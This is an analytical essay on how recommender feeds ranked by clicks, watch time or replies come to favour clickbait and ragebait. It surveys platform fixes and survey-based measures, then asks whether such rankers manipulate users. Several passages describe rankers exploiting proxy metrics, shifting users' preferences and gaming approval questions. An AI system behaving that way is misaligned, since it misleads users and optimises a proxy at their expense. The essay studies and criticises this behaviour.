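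Ranking by watch time also favours videos that delay what viewers came to see. A video about a bridge collapse can keep people watching for eight minutes by showing the collapse at the end. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, acknowledged the problem in a September 2026 interview that PPC Land summarises, describing a viewer who waits for a payoff that never arrives. This is still a one-step exploit because it happens within one video.

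### Facebook's repeated repairs

Facebook reported a similar problem. El-Arini and Tang (2014) wrote in *News Feed FYI* that headlines which withhold information tend to get many clicks, so the feed showed those posts to more people and placed them higher. But when Facebook surveyed people, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

El-Arini and Tang worked at Facebook, so this is close to an admission that ranking by clicks had favoured clickbait. It doesn't establish that a model had learned to recognise clickbait wording, because a feed that promoted any post with many clicks would also have favoured clickbait.

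Facebook responded by adding two signals that didn't require analysing the headline. The first was whether people came straight back after clicking a link. The second compared clicks with likes, comments and shares, since a link that many people open but few discuss may have disappointed them. Digiday objected that the first signal could penalise publishers who deliver news efficiently. For example, a reader needs only a few seconds to learn that a bridge will reopen on Monday.

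More changes followed:

- **February 2016:** Facebook found that ranking by clicks, likes and comments encouraged provocative headlines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook tries to deliver more meaningful content, less clickbait*. It began to include more stories that people enjoy without necessarily clicking or commenting.
- **April 2016:** Facebook started using reading time, but only up to a threshold, so that long articles would not gain an unfair advantage, Fortune (2016) reported.
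- **August 2016:** The 2014 update had helped, but some publishers still relied on clickbait, according to Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016). The company added a system that identifies phrases common in clickbait headlines.
- **May 2017:** Facebook reduced its promotion of stories whose headlines withhold or exaggerate information.
- **August 2017:** Spammers were posting still images as videos, probably because the feed heavily promoted video, and adding fake play buttons to pictures. Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook was changing the ranking again to catch them.

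This history gives some support to the supply-side explanation, because publishers changed their posts to suit the feed. The fake videos didn't need provocative wording, since the feed ranked their format higher. But the ranking rules gave publishers the reason to make these changes.

### Four targets, four winners

X had a similar problem with replies, which its former head of product blamed for ragebait. In the invented example below, a feed can show one of four football videos to 1,000 people.

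| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Replies | Satisfied viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You won't believe this goal" | 80 | 1 | 80 | 2 | 16 |
| Countdown that saves the best goal for last | 50 | 9 | 450 | 2 | 20 |
| Rant about a rival club's fans | 40 | 3 | 120 | 12 | 14 |
| Plain match highlights | 50 | 5 | 250 | 2 | 40 |

A ranker that counts clicks picks the first video, one that counts minutes watched picks the countdown, and one that counts replies picks the rant. A ranker picks the highlights only if the platform has data on which viewers were satisfied.

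Combining the targets helps, because a video then has to do fairly well on several of them. But the result depends on the weights. If a reply counts as much as 50 minutes of viewing, the rant wins with 720 points to the countdown's 550.

### Asking people directly

Platforms use surveys to find out who was satisfied. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Because most people don't answer, YouTube also trains a model to predict how everyone would have answered. It checks the model against survey answers held back from training. But those answers also come from people who fill in surveys, so the check may miss errors in the model's predictions for people who never do.

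In a 2020 Google paper, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues found that users answered only about 2% of surveys, and that satisfied users were more likely to answer.

Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 people, of whom 700 are satisfied. If 3% of the satisfied people and 1% of the others respond, the platform gets 21 good ratings and 3 bad ones. It would conclude that 87.5% of people are satisfied, when the true figure is 70%.

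Google's team corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from people who seldom respond:

weight = 1 / P(this person answers)

In the example, each good rating would count about 33 times and each bad one 100 times, which gives the correct 700 and 300. A real platform has to estimate the response rates from features of the user, the video and the situation. If two people have identical features and only the happier one answers, the correction can't fix the error. The team also limited the weights, because a few answers with very large weights make the estimates unstable. In live tests, the method reduced unsatisfying viewing, especially among people who rarely answered.

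Selective response can also bias an A/B test, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains. Suppose a new feed leaves actual satisfaction at 70% but makes unhappy users half as likely to respond. The expected number of bad ratings falls from 3 to 1.5, and measured satisfaction rises from 87.5% to about 93%. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the new feed changes who responds.

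*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok adds weighted predictions of survey answers to its ranking score, much as X adds predicted replies. The possible answers include "I don't like it" and complaints that a video is sexual, hateful or uninteresting. After TikTok launched the system, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These effects are modest, but reports and dislikes are measured outside the survey, so the drops are harder to explain by who answered it. Yu and colleagues also warn that some people may answer at random.

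A survey can measure satisfaction accurately and still be a poor guide to quality. Fortune (2019) reported that loyal fans of YouTube stars typically give glowing survey responses, even when critics find the stars' videos troubling. YouTube points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it uses human raters to train models that promote authoritative news and demote what it calls borderline content.

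### Which question to ask

In January 2026, Meta described adding a survey to the ranking of Facebook Reels, its short videos. The survey asks viewers how well a video matches their interests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers agreed with less than half of the good matches the rules identified.

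Meta then trained a small model on the survey answers, using the main ranker's existing predictions as inputs. The combination of predictions can be informative because a high chance of a click with a low chance of a like may mean that a video will disappoint. Facebook looked for the same pattern in 2014. Precision rose to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

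In *Retentive Relevance*, another team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) compared three survey questions on a large video feed. They tested whether the answers helped a model predict if someone would return the next day.

| Survey question added to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
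| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |

The team built the first question into the ranking. The question of whether a video was worth someone's time seems closer to what a user would want the feed to optimise, but the answers didn't help predict who would come back. Someone with a habit they dislike could honestly say they are very likely to return. Choosing a survey question by how well it predicts return visits is therefore a kind of outer loop that could favour habit-forming videos, even though the data come from stated preferences.

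In the 14-day experiment that followed, however, people seemed happier with their feeds. "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%, while sessions per user rose by just 0.03%. Bakhshi and colleagues note that these short-term results don't establish lasting value to users.

### Buttons that few people press

Platforms can also collect preferences through buttons, such as Facebook's Show More and Show Less, which let users object to a post without waiting for a survey. Meta says some users like a post and then ask to see fewer similar posts. A model trained only on likes would get those cases wrong.

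Few people use buttons like these, while likes and other interactions give Facebook billions of examples. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 US adults and found that 44% didn't know YouTube's "Not interested" button existed. Those who knew about it often used it, and rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5.

Design changes can make signals such as dislikes weaker or harder to compare over time. In June 2026, YouTube replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart, according to PPC Land. A model that relied on dislikes would need another source of that information.

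### Four penalties for clickbait

A platform can also target clickbait directly. *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System* (Blahut, Koupil and colleagues, 2025) reports live tests of four methods at Seznam, a Czech company whose feed of news, articles, videos and podcasts has millions of daily users. All four methods used a separate language model that scores each title from 0 (not clickbait) to 1 (clickbait).

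The simplest method leaves the ranker unchanged and multiplies each item's final score by a number that depends on its clickbait score. With the settings Seznam used, a title with a clickbait score of 0.1 keeps about 98% of its ranking score, one with 0.3 keeps 70%, and one with 0.5 keeps about 42%, with a minimum of 40% for any title. In the earlier example of two headlines with click rates of 6% and 4%, a clickbait score of 0.5 would lower the provocative headline's score to about 2.5%, so the plain one would rank first.

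The second method gives the ranker the clickbait score during training, through a small side branch that bypasses the main network. When the ranker is in use, Seznam sets this input to zero for every item. The side branch is meant to account for the extra clicks that clickbait attracts, so that removing its contribution leaves only what people value.

The third method changes the training objective by adding this term, where c is the clickbait score and p is the predicted click probability:

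reward = log((1 − c)/c) × (2p − 1)

For a title with c = 0.9, the logarithm is about −2.2. Lowering p from 6% to 4% raises the reward from about 1.93 to 2.02, so the model learns to predict fewer clicks for clickbait than it really gets. For a title with c = 0.1 the effect is reversed, and at c = 0.5 the term is zero. (The paper calls this term both a reward and a loss, but the formula as printed penalises clickbait only if training maximises it.)

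The fourth method uses reinforcement learning to train the ranker to avoid clickbait, with a penalty for moving too far from the original ranker's predictions. It samples articles from the catalogue, so the model can learn about articles that nobody has clicked on yet.

| Method | Heavy clickbait shown | Clicks | Time spent | Immediate exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the final score | −77.9% | −2.9% | −1.5% | −3.3% |
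| Side branch, set to zero | −12.1% | −0.6% | +0.8% | −0.3% |
| Extra training term | −81.4% | −14.7% | +2.2% | −13.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | −43.5% | −14.6% | −3.2% | −6.1% |

"Immediate exits" is the share of clicks after which the reader leaves at once. Blahut and colleagues preferred the first method, which removed most of the heavy clickbait with little loss of clicks. With the extra training term, people clicked much less but spent slightly more time reading, which is roughly what we would expect if many of the lost clicks had been disappointing. The team also found that some clickbait titles keep readers interested, so a penalty based on the title alone will demote some articles that people would have enjoyed.

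All four methods depend on the model that scores the titles. Seznam kept that model fixed during the tests. Publishers could eventually learn to write headlines that it doesn't recognise, as they seem to have done on Facebook.

### Why removing a wording feature may not help

Setting the clickbait input to zero had a much weaker effect than the other methods. One possible reason is that a ranker can store the same information elsewhere. Many recommenders learn a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each item. In the simplest case, this is a single number that raises or lowers the item's predicted click rate:

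log-odds of a click = baseline + wording weight + item's own number

In the earlier example, the provocative headline needs an extra 0.43 on the log-odds scale to get from a 4% prediction to 6%. Training can divide this between the last two terms in different ways:

| Wording weight | Item's own number | Prediction | Prediction without the wording weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0 | 6% | 4% |
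| 0.10 | 0.33 | 6% | 5.5% |
| 0 | 0.43 | 6% | 6% |

All three versions fit this headline's clicks equally well, but removing the wording weight brings the provocative headline level with the plain one only in the first. If the platform deletes the wording feature and retrains, the model will end up close to the last row once the headline has enough clicks, because it can still learn that people click on this item.

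Removing the feature could help with new headlines, since the numbers the model learns for each headline are still uninformative. This advantage might not last long. Seznam updates its model every five minutes, so a popular headline could soon build up a record. Some models also learn numbers for each author. TikTok's survey model, for example, has embeddings for users, videos and authors. A click predictor built the same way could give a new video a high score because its author's earlier titles drew clicks.

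This explanation may not account for Seznam's result, because the team didn't test what its ranker had stored. Perhaps the side branch worked as intended, and most of the remaining clickbait was there because people found it worth reading. Giving the ranker two wordings of the same headline, as in the test described earlier, would help settle this.

### Training on ratings after clicks

Another option is to train the ranker on clicks first, then adjust it using ratings. The method that Chidambaram and colleagues prefer, which weights logged examples by exp(r/λ), has this effect on the chance of recommending an item:

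new chance ∝ old chance × exp(rating / λ)

Suppose a recommender trained to copy users' clicks shows a clickbait article 60% of the time and a plain one 40% of the time. Readers give the clickbait article 2 out of 5 and the plain one 4. The plain article's share then depends on λ:

| Method | Plain article's share |
|---|---|
| Copy clicks | 40% |
| Multiply by the rating | 57% |
| λ = 2 | 64% |
| λ = 1 | 83% |
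| λ = 0.5 | 97% |

Multiplying by the rating leaves the popular article with much of its advantage, while a small λ almost eliminates that advantage. But a small λ also magnifies errors in the ratings. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that someone may rate the same item differently depending on mood or context. They found an intermediate λ worked best on every dataset they tried.

The method works only if r measures something better than clicks. If r comes from voluntary ratings, the data have the same gaps as the surveys. A platform could fill those gaps with a model that predicts the missing ratings, but then the recommender could learn to choose items that the model overrates.

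### Longer horizons as a cure for clickbait

YouTube's 2012 change also lengthened the recommender's horizon. YouTube wrote that it now favoured videos that increased viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". It told creators that making their videos shorter or longer wouldn't necessarily help, because the target was the length of the whole viewing session.

This was a sensible response to clickbait, which does much of its harm after the click. Suppose a misleading video gets two minutes of viewing before the viewer closes the app, while an honest one gets five minutes and leads to ten more. A ranker that counts clicks scores the two videos equally once each is clicked, while one that counts minutes across the whole session scores them 2 and 15.

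YouTube later reported a result that may show this delayed harm. Demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. The videos may have held people's attention at the time but made them less likely to return, or the ranker may have overestimated how long people would watch them. YouTube published only the total, but daily figures would help distinguish these explanations. If the videos made people less likely to return, the gain from demoting them should grow over the weeks, whereas correcting bad predictions should help from the first day.

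The new risk is that a system judged on long-term use can gain by changing its users, as the simulated recommenders did when they shifted people's interests. By 2026, according to Beaupré, YouTube's objective was long-term value to users, measured by whether they return and feel that the platform delivered that value. Return visits alone would count a compulsive viewer as a success, so it matters how much weight users' own sense of value gets. Beaupré said that the weights vary between people and over time for the same person.

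Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated a possible safeguard with two modules. One earned a reward when users accepted a recommendation, and the other when they stopped using the platform. When the modules learned separately, addictive behaviour fell, but many simulated users eventually left for good. Updating both modules after every interaction gave a more stable balance between social media and healthier activities. A company using this design would have to accept a recommender that sometimes steers people off its platform. So far, the evidence comes only from simple simulated users.

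### What companies choose to publish

The most convincing parts of the companies' accounts are the embarrassing ones, since Facebook had little reason to invent the spread of clickbait in its feed, nor YouTube a 20% fall in views. Still, Facebook made its disclosure while announcing a fix, and describing an old system's faults can make its replacement look better. YouTube gave the 20% figure in a 2021 post, nine years after the change, and presented the lost views as justified by the greater value to viewers.

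Published experiments also tend to be successes. Meta reported that satisfaction and engagement rose together, and YouTube reported that demoting tabloid content increased watch time. If a company found that users preferred a feed that reduced their viewing time by 5%, it might not launch the feed or mention it. We therefore can't conclude from these cases that satisfaction and engagement usually rise together. Seznam's paper is more informative because it includes methods that performed badly, and all four methods reduced clicks.

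Some results depend on definitions that outsiders can't check. YouTube says its 2019 changes led to a 70% drop in the time US viewers spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The company's own system classifies videos as borderline, so the figure doesn't include harmful videos that the system missed.

A randomised test inside a company is still better evidence about the effect of a ranking change than most outside audits, because the company controls the ranker. The published tests show that changing a target or adding a penalty can change what people see and how they react. None gave a live ranker the same post in two wordings, so they don't establish how much of the old problem came from a model that had learned to favour provocative language.

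Outside researchers could run that test if platforms let them. Carroll and colleagues write that companies rarely permit such studies because the findings might damage their reputations. Without these studies, outsiders have to rely on company accounts such as Beaupré's 2026 interview, which a YouTube employee conducted for a channel the company runs. PPC Land found no published data behind the interview's main claims. Outsiders would learn more from even a short annual list of the ranking changes a platform had tested, including those it rejected, with their effects on clicks, time spent and survey answers.

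## Whether exploiting provocative wording counts as manipulation

Even if a platform published every test it had run, people could still disagree about whether to call the result manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reviewed existing definitions of manipulation and found that they differ along four axes: the system's incentives, its intent, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm.

In the earlier headline example, the provocative headline produces 18 satisfied reads and 42 disappointing clicks per 1,000 impressions, while the plain one produces 30 satisfied reads and 10 disappointing clicks. After retraining, the feed ranks the provocative headline first.

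### Incentive

A system has an incentive to do whatever its training rewards. Here, the cycle of ranking and retraining rewards clicks, and provocation is only one way to get them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that can show someone either the kind of programme they like or something addictive. The person watches in both cases, so the incentive favours neither. In the headline example, the incentive favours the provocative headline because it gets two more clicks per hundred impressions. If an honest headline got clicks on 7% of impressions, the incentive would favour that headline instead.

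### Three definitions of intent

A system can do by accident something it has an incentive to do. Suppose a feed shows a provocative headline to one reader as part of random exploration and to another because it ranked first. Both see the same words, but only the second reader sees them because of their predicted effect. Carroll and colleagues use intent to separate accidents from systematic patterns, without claiming that the system has a mind.

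Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A click ranker meets this condition in a minimal sense, because it estimates how many clicks each headline would get and picks the highest, which is a one-step plan. Someone who thinks that planning requires several steps, or some model of the reader's mind, would disagree. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what counts.

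*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intent in terms of cause and effect. An agent intends an action if it had an alternative and expected none to turn out better. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

Applying this definition requires knowing the agent's beliefs and goals, which are usually hard to find inside a neural network. For a click ranker, we can treat the predicted probabilities as beliefs and clicks as the goal. If the plain headline had been certain to get the same clicks, the ranker would have had no reason to prefer the provocative one, so it intends the clicks. If both headlines had disappointed readers equally, it would still have chosen the provocative one, so the disappointment is a side effect, like the death of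 one person when someone diverts a runaway trolley to save five.

It is less clear whether the ranker intends to arouse curiosity. Suppose that in the causal model, the headline causes curiosity, which causes the click. A plain headline that made the same readers curious would work just as well, so the ranker intends the curiosity as a means. But if the model has no variable for curiosity, the ranker can't intend it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of model. A click predictor may contain nothing that corresponds to curiosity, in which case the ranker exploits an impulse while intending only the click.

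Ward and colleagues found that this definition can wrongly imply that a system intends an outcome it has no power over, such as a viewer falling asleep with the app still playing. Their version counts only outcomes the system believes it can affect. In a feed, this would exclude an accidental click on whatever is at the top.

A third approach comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this definition could help measure intent. For example, if readers tire of provocative headlines and the click rate falls from 6% to 2%, a system that pursues clicks should switch to the plain headline.

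### The fixed model and the retraining process

A fixed model would keep predicting 6% and showing the provocative headline. If the model were retrained on the new reactions, it would predict 2%, and the plain headline would rank first. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for a thermostat. If a heater began to cool the room, the thermostat wouldn't adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. So they count the thermostat as an agent only when they include the process that created it.

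| Definition of intent | Fixed model plus sorting | Retraining process |
|---|---|---|
| Plans towards an objective | Yes, in a thin sense | Yes, in a thin sense |
| Chooses the headline for the sake of clicks | Yes, if clicks count as its goal | Yes |
| Adapts if its actions have different effects | No | Yes |

The difference is smaller for rankers like X's, which take a user's history as input. If someone stops replying to provocative posts, the ranker may predict fewer replies from that person without being retrained.

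The retraining process is the better thing to judge, because it produces the preference for provocative wording. But that process includes the engineers who choose the metric and decide which ranker wins an A/B test, and they would probably choose another metric if clicks stopped bringing in money. As we include more of the process, the intent becomes clearer, but more of it is the intent of people.

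Ward and colleagues also propose testing a system without looking inside it, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A platform could edit a copy of its logs so that plain headlines got as many clicks as provocative ones, then retrain the ranker. If the new ranker no longer favoured provocative wording, the old one had favoured it because it got more clicks. Guaranteeing that readers were satisfied would not change the ranking, because the predictor doesn't use data on satisfaction.

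### Covertness

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Many readers recognise a provocative headline as clickbait, but fewer will know that the feed chose it because similar people had clicked on similar wording. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques that covers cases where people don't notice an attempt to influence them, don't know how it works, or don't realise what it does to their decisions. A reader might notice the attempt without knowing how it works or what it does to their decisions, so the feed is partly covert, and more so for some readers than others.

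Researchers can't simply ask people whether a feed influenced them, because the question may prompt them to say yes. Publishing a recommender's code doesn't make its influence overt to most users, since few will read it.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. For them, influence that people know about counts as persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they object. But a guilt trip can work on someone who knows what is happening, so Franklin and colleagues treat covertness as only a proxy. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that defining manipulation as hidden shifts the burden to its victims, who must learn to spot it. If a feed labelled the headline "shown because you are likely to click" and people still clicked as often and regretted it as much, the label would have made the influence less covert without helping them.

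### Harm

One definition that Carroll and colleagues cite is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. The answer depends on what would have happened instead. Count each satisfied read as worth 1 and each disappointing click as costing c:

| Shown to 1,000 readers | Total value |
|---|---|
| Plain headline | 30 − 10c |
| Provocative headline | 18 − 42c |
| Neither | 0 |

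The provocative headline is worse than the plain one even if disappointment carries no penalty, but it is better than showing neither if c is below about 0.43. So it is harmful compared with what the feed could have shown, though perhaps not compared with having no feed.

The harm from one click, such as ten wasted seconds, is hardly significant. This could matter legally because the European Parliament's June 2023 version of the EU AI Act, which Franklin and colleagues quote, prohibited manipulative techniques only if they caused, or were likely to cause, significant harm.

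Philosophers don't usually think manipulation has to cause harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that people still debate whether a nudge is wrongfully manipulative when it benefits its target. A feed that tricked people into reading excellent science journalism might also be manipulative.

### A click as a choice

The best defence of the feed is that it gives people what they choose. Economists often treat a choice as evidence of a preference, and nobody forces readers to click. Most people know roughly what to expect from a headline like "You won't believe this goal". A click takes a few seconds, so a 30% chance of a good read may be worth it. Surveys are imperfect evidence too, since people may misreport their preferences or respond to the wording of the question, as Ashton and Franklin (2022) note in *Solutions to preference manipulation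 in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*.

Critics may also call wording manipulative out of snobbery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire suggested that George Akerlof and Robert Shiller criticised various marketing practices as manipulative in *Phishing for Phools* because they found consumers' choices irrational. Someone who dislikes tabloids could make the same mistake about their readers.

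But readers click before they have seen the article. A click therefore reflects what they expected, and a misleading headline can raise expectations without improving the article. In the example, the readers themselves are disappointed, so the criticism doesn't depend on anyone else's taste. Readers' choices also depend on what the feed offers, and someone who sees only the provocative version can't reveal a preference for the plain one. In the earlier two-system model, a person's impulsive side can also choose things that the reflective side would refuse.

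The defence still holds for readers who know what they are getting and are glad they clicked. A platform could estimate how common these readers are by showing a random group of users an accurate one-line summary below the headline. If the click rate stayed near 6%, the ranker was probably recommending something people want. If it fell to 2%, most of the clicks had depended on what the headline left out.

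### Who the manipulator would be

Another objection is that manipulation needs a manipulator. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Robert Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept. For Noggle, a manipulator intentionally leads someone into faulty attitudes, such as a false belief or a fear that the situation doesn't justify. Unlike a click predictor, a writer who describes a ten-minute train delay as "chaos" has a view on which fears are justified, and executives know that they are rewarding clicks. Blaming the algorithm could excuse these writers and executives, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible.

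But sometimes nobody intends to trick anyone. Klenk describes software that runs A/B tests and automatically installs the winning design. The person who switched it on may only have wanted more sales, but the winning design might still exploit customers. In a feed, every writer could sincerely believe that their headline was fair, and an engineer could choose clicks as a rough measure of interest, yet the ranker could still favor headlines that happened to mislead people. The philosopher Marcia Baron proposes a weaker requirement than intent to trick, in which a manipulator aims to get someone to do something and is reckless about how. A company that ranks by clicks and never checks whether people regret them might meet this requirement.

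We can also assign blame without finding an intention to trick. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this formula:

blame = increase in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The larger N is, the less the company's costs reduce its blame. The provocative headline raises the chance of a disappointing click from 1% to 4.2% per impression, an increase of 0.032. If showing the plain headline would cost the company 20 units and N is 100, the blame is 0.032 × 0.8, or about 0.026. That is small, but a large feed involves millions of these choices. Not knowing the probabilities doesn't necessarily excuse the company. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings by what the warnings would have revealed. A platform that never surveys its readers is in a similar position.

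Publishers have a better excuse, because one who switches to plain headlines may lose the slot to a rival. They are like the fishermen in another of the paper's examples, who can each do little to save the fish stocks if everyone else overfishes. The company, however, can change the rules for all publishers at once. So the objection is right that people bear the responsibility, but that doesn't settle whether the influence itself is manipulative.

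### Influence without deliberation

On a third view, influence is manipulation if it bypasses people's deliberation, no matter who or what is responsible. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition along these lines that doesn't require intent. This view is appealing in the case of the two readers who saw the same headline, one by chance and one because of its rank. If the wording bypassed both readers' judgement, it seems arbitrary to say that the feed manipulated only one of them. Regulators using this definition also wouldn't need to prove what a neural network intended.

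Much harmless influence also bypasses deliberation. "Tsunami warning: leave the coast now" works quickly and through fear, but it would be strange to call it manipulative. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too broad. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. The word "deliberately" excludes more harmless cases, but it makes intent a requirement again.

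Klenk proposes that influence is manipulative when someone chooses the means because it works, and not to show the other person good reasons. This covers recommenders that select content to hold people's attention, whether or not anyone meant to trick them. It also covers a click ranker, since its score doesn't measure whether a headline gives people a good reason to read. But that is equally true when the ranker puts the tsunami warning first, so Klenk's criterion is a criticism of ranking by clicks in general, not just of provocative wording.

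Calling a headline manipulative seems most justified when it gets clicks that well-informed readers wouldn't give it, and the company knows this or should have found out. Neither the tsunami warning nor a rant that people are glad to have read would count as manipulation by that standard.

### Asking people what they would want on reflection

Platforms could also ask people about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone might enjoy rants about a rival football club but wish they didn't, which Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure. Someone else might be happy to enjoy the same rants. Because both people click, a platform can't distinguish them from the click log.

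Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. Ashton and Franklin suggest showing people what the system has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and letting them correct it. They also propose asking for consent before showing something likely to change a person's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. Such consent would do less to prevent one-step manipulation, which can exploit a preference without changing it.

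For headlines, a platform could ask whether people want their feed to show more like this one, and use the answers in its ranking:

score = P(click) + w × P(approval)

If 50% of readers approve of the provocative headline and 90% approve of the plain one, the plain one ranks first when w is above 0.05. The survey can't determine what w should be, and the platform has a conflict of interest in choosing it because a high w may reduce its clicks.

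Even when users say clearly what they want, the platform has to interpret their answer. Ashton and Franklin point out that having a guilty pleasure doesn't mean wanting to be rid of it. A person who asks for serious news on Monday morning may want gossip on Friday night, and the platform has to decide which request to follow. Carroll and colleagues add that it may be unethical to respect some meta-preferences, such as wanting a feed that makes you hate a minority more. Less extreme requests can also have side effects. For example, when Twitter users got the tweets they asked for, they saw less from their political opponents.

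Ashton and Franklin also warn that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences and so make its other influence look legitimate. A myopic ranker has no incentive to do this over many steps, but it could still exploit the approval question in a single step. If it learned that people approve of headlines that sound educational, it might promote "The essay every thoughtful person should read", even if the essay disappointed most people who opened it.
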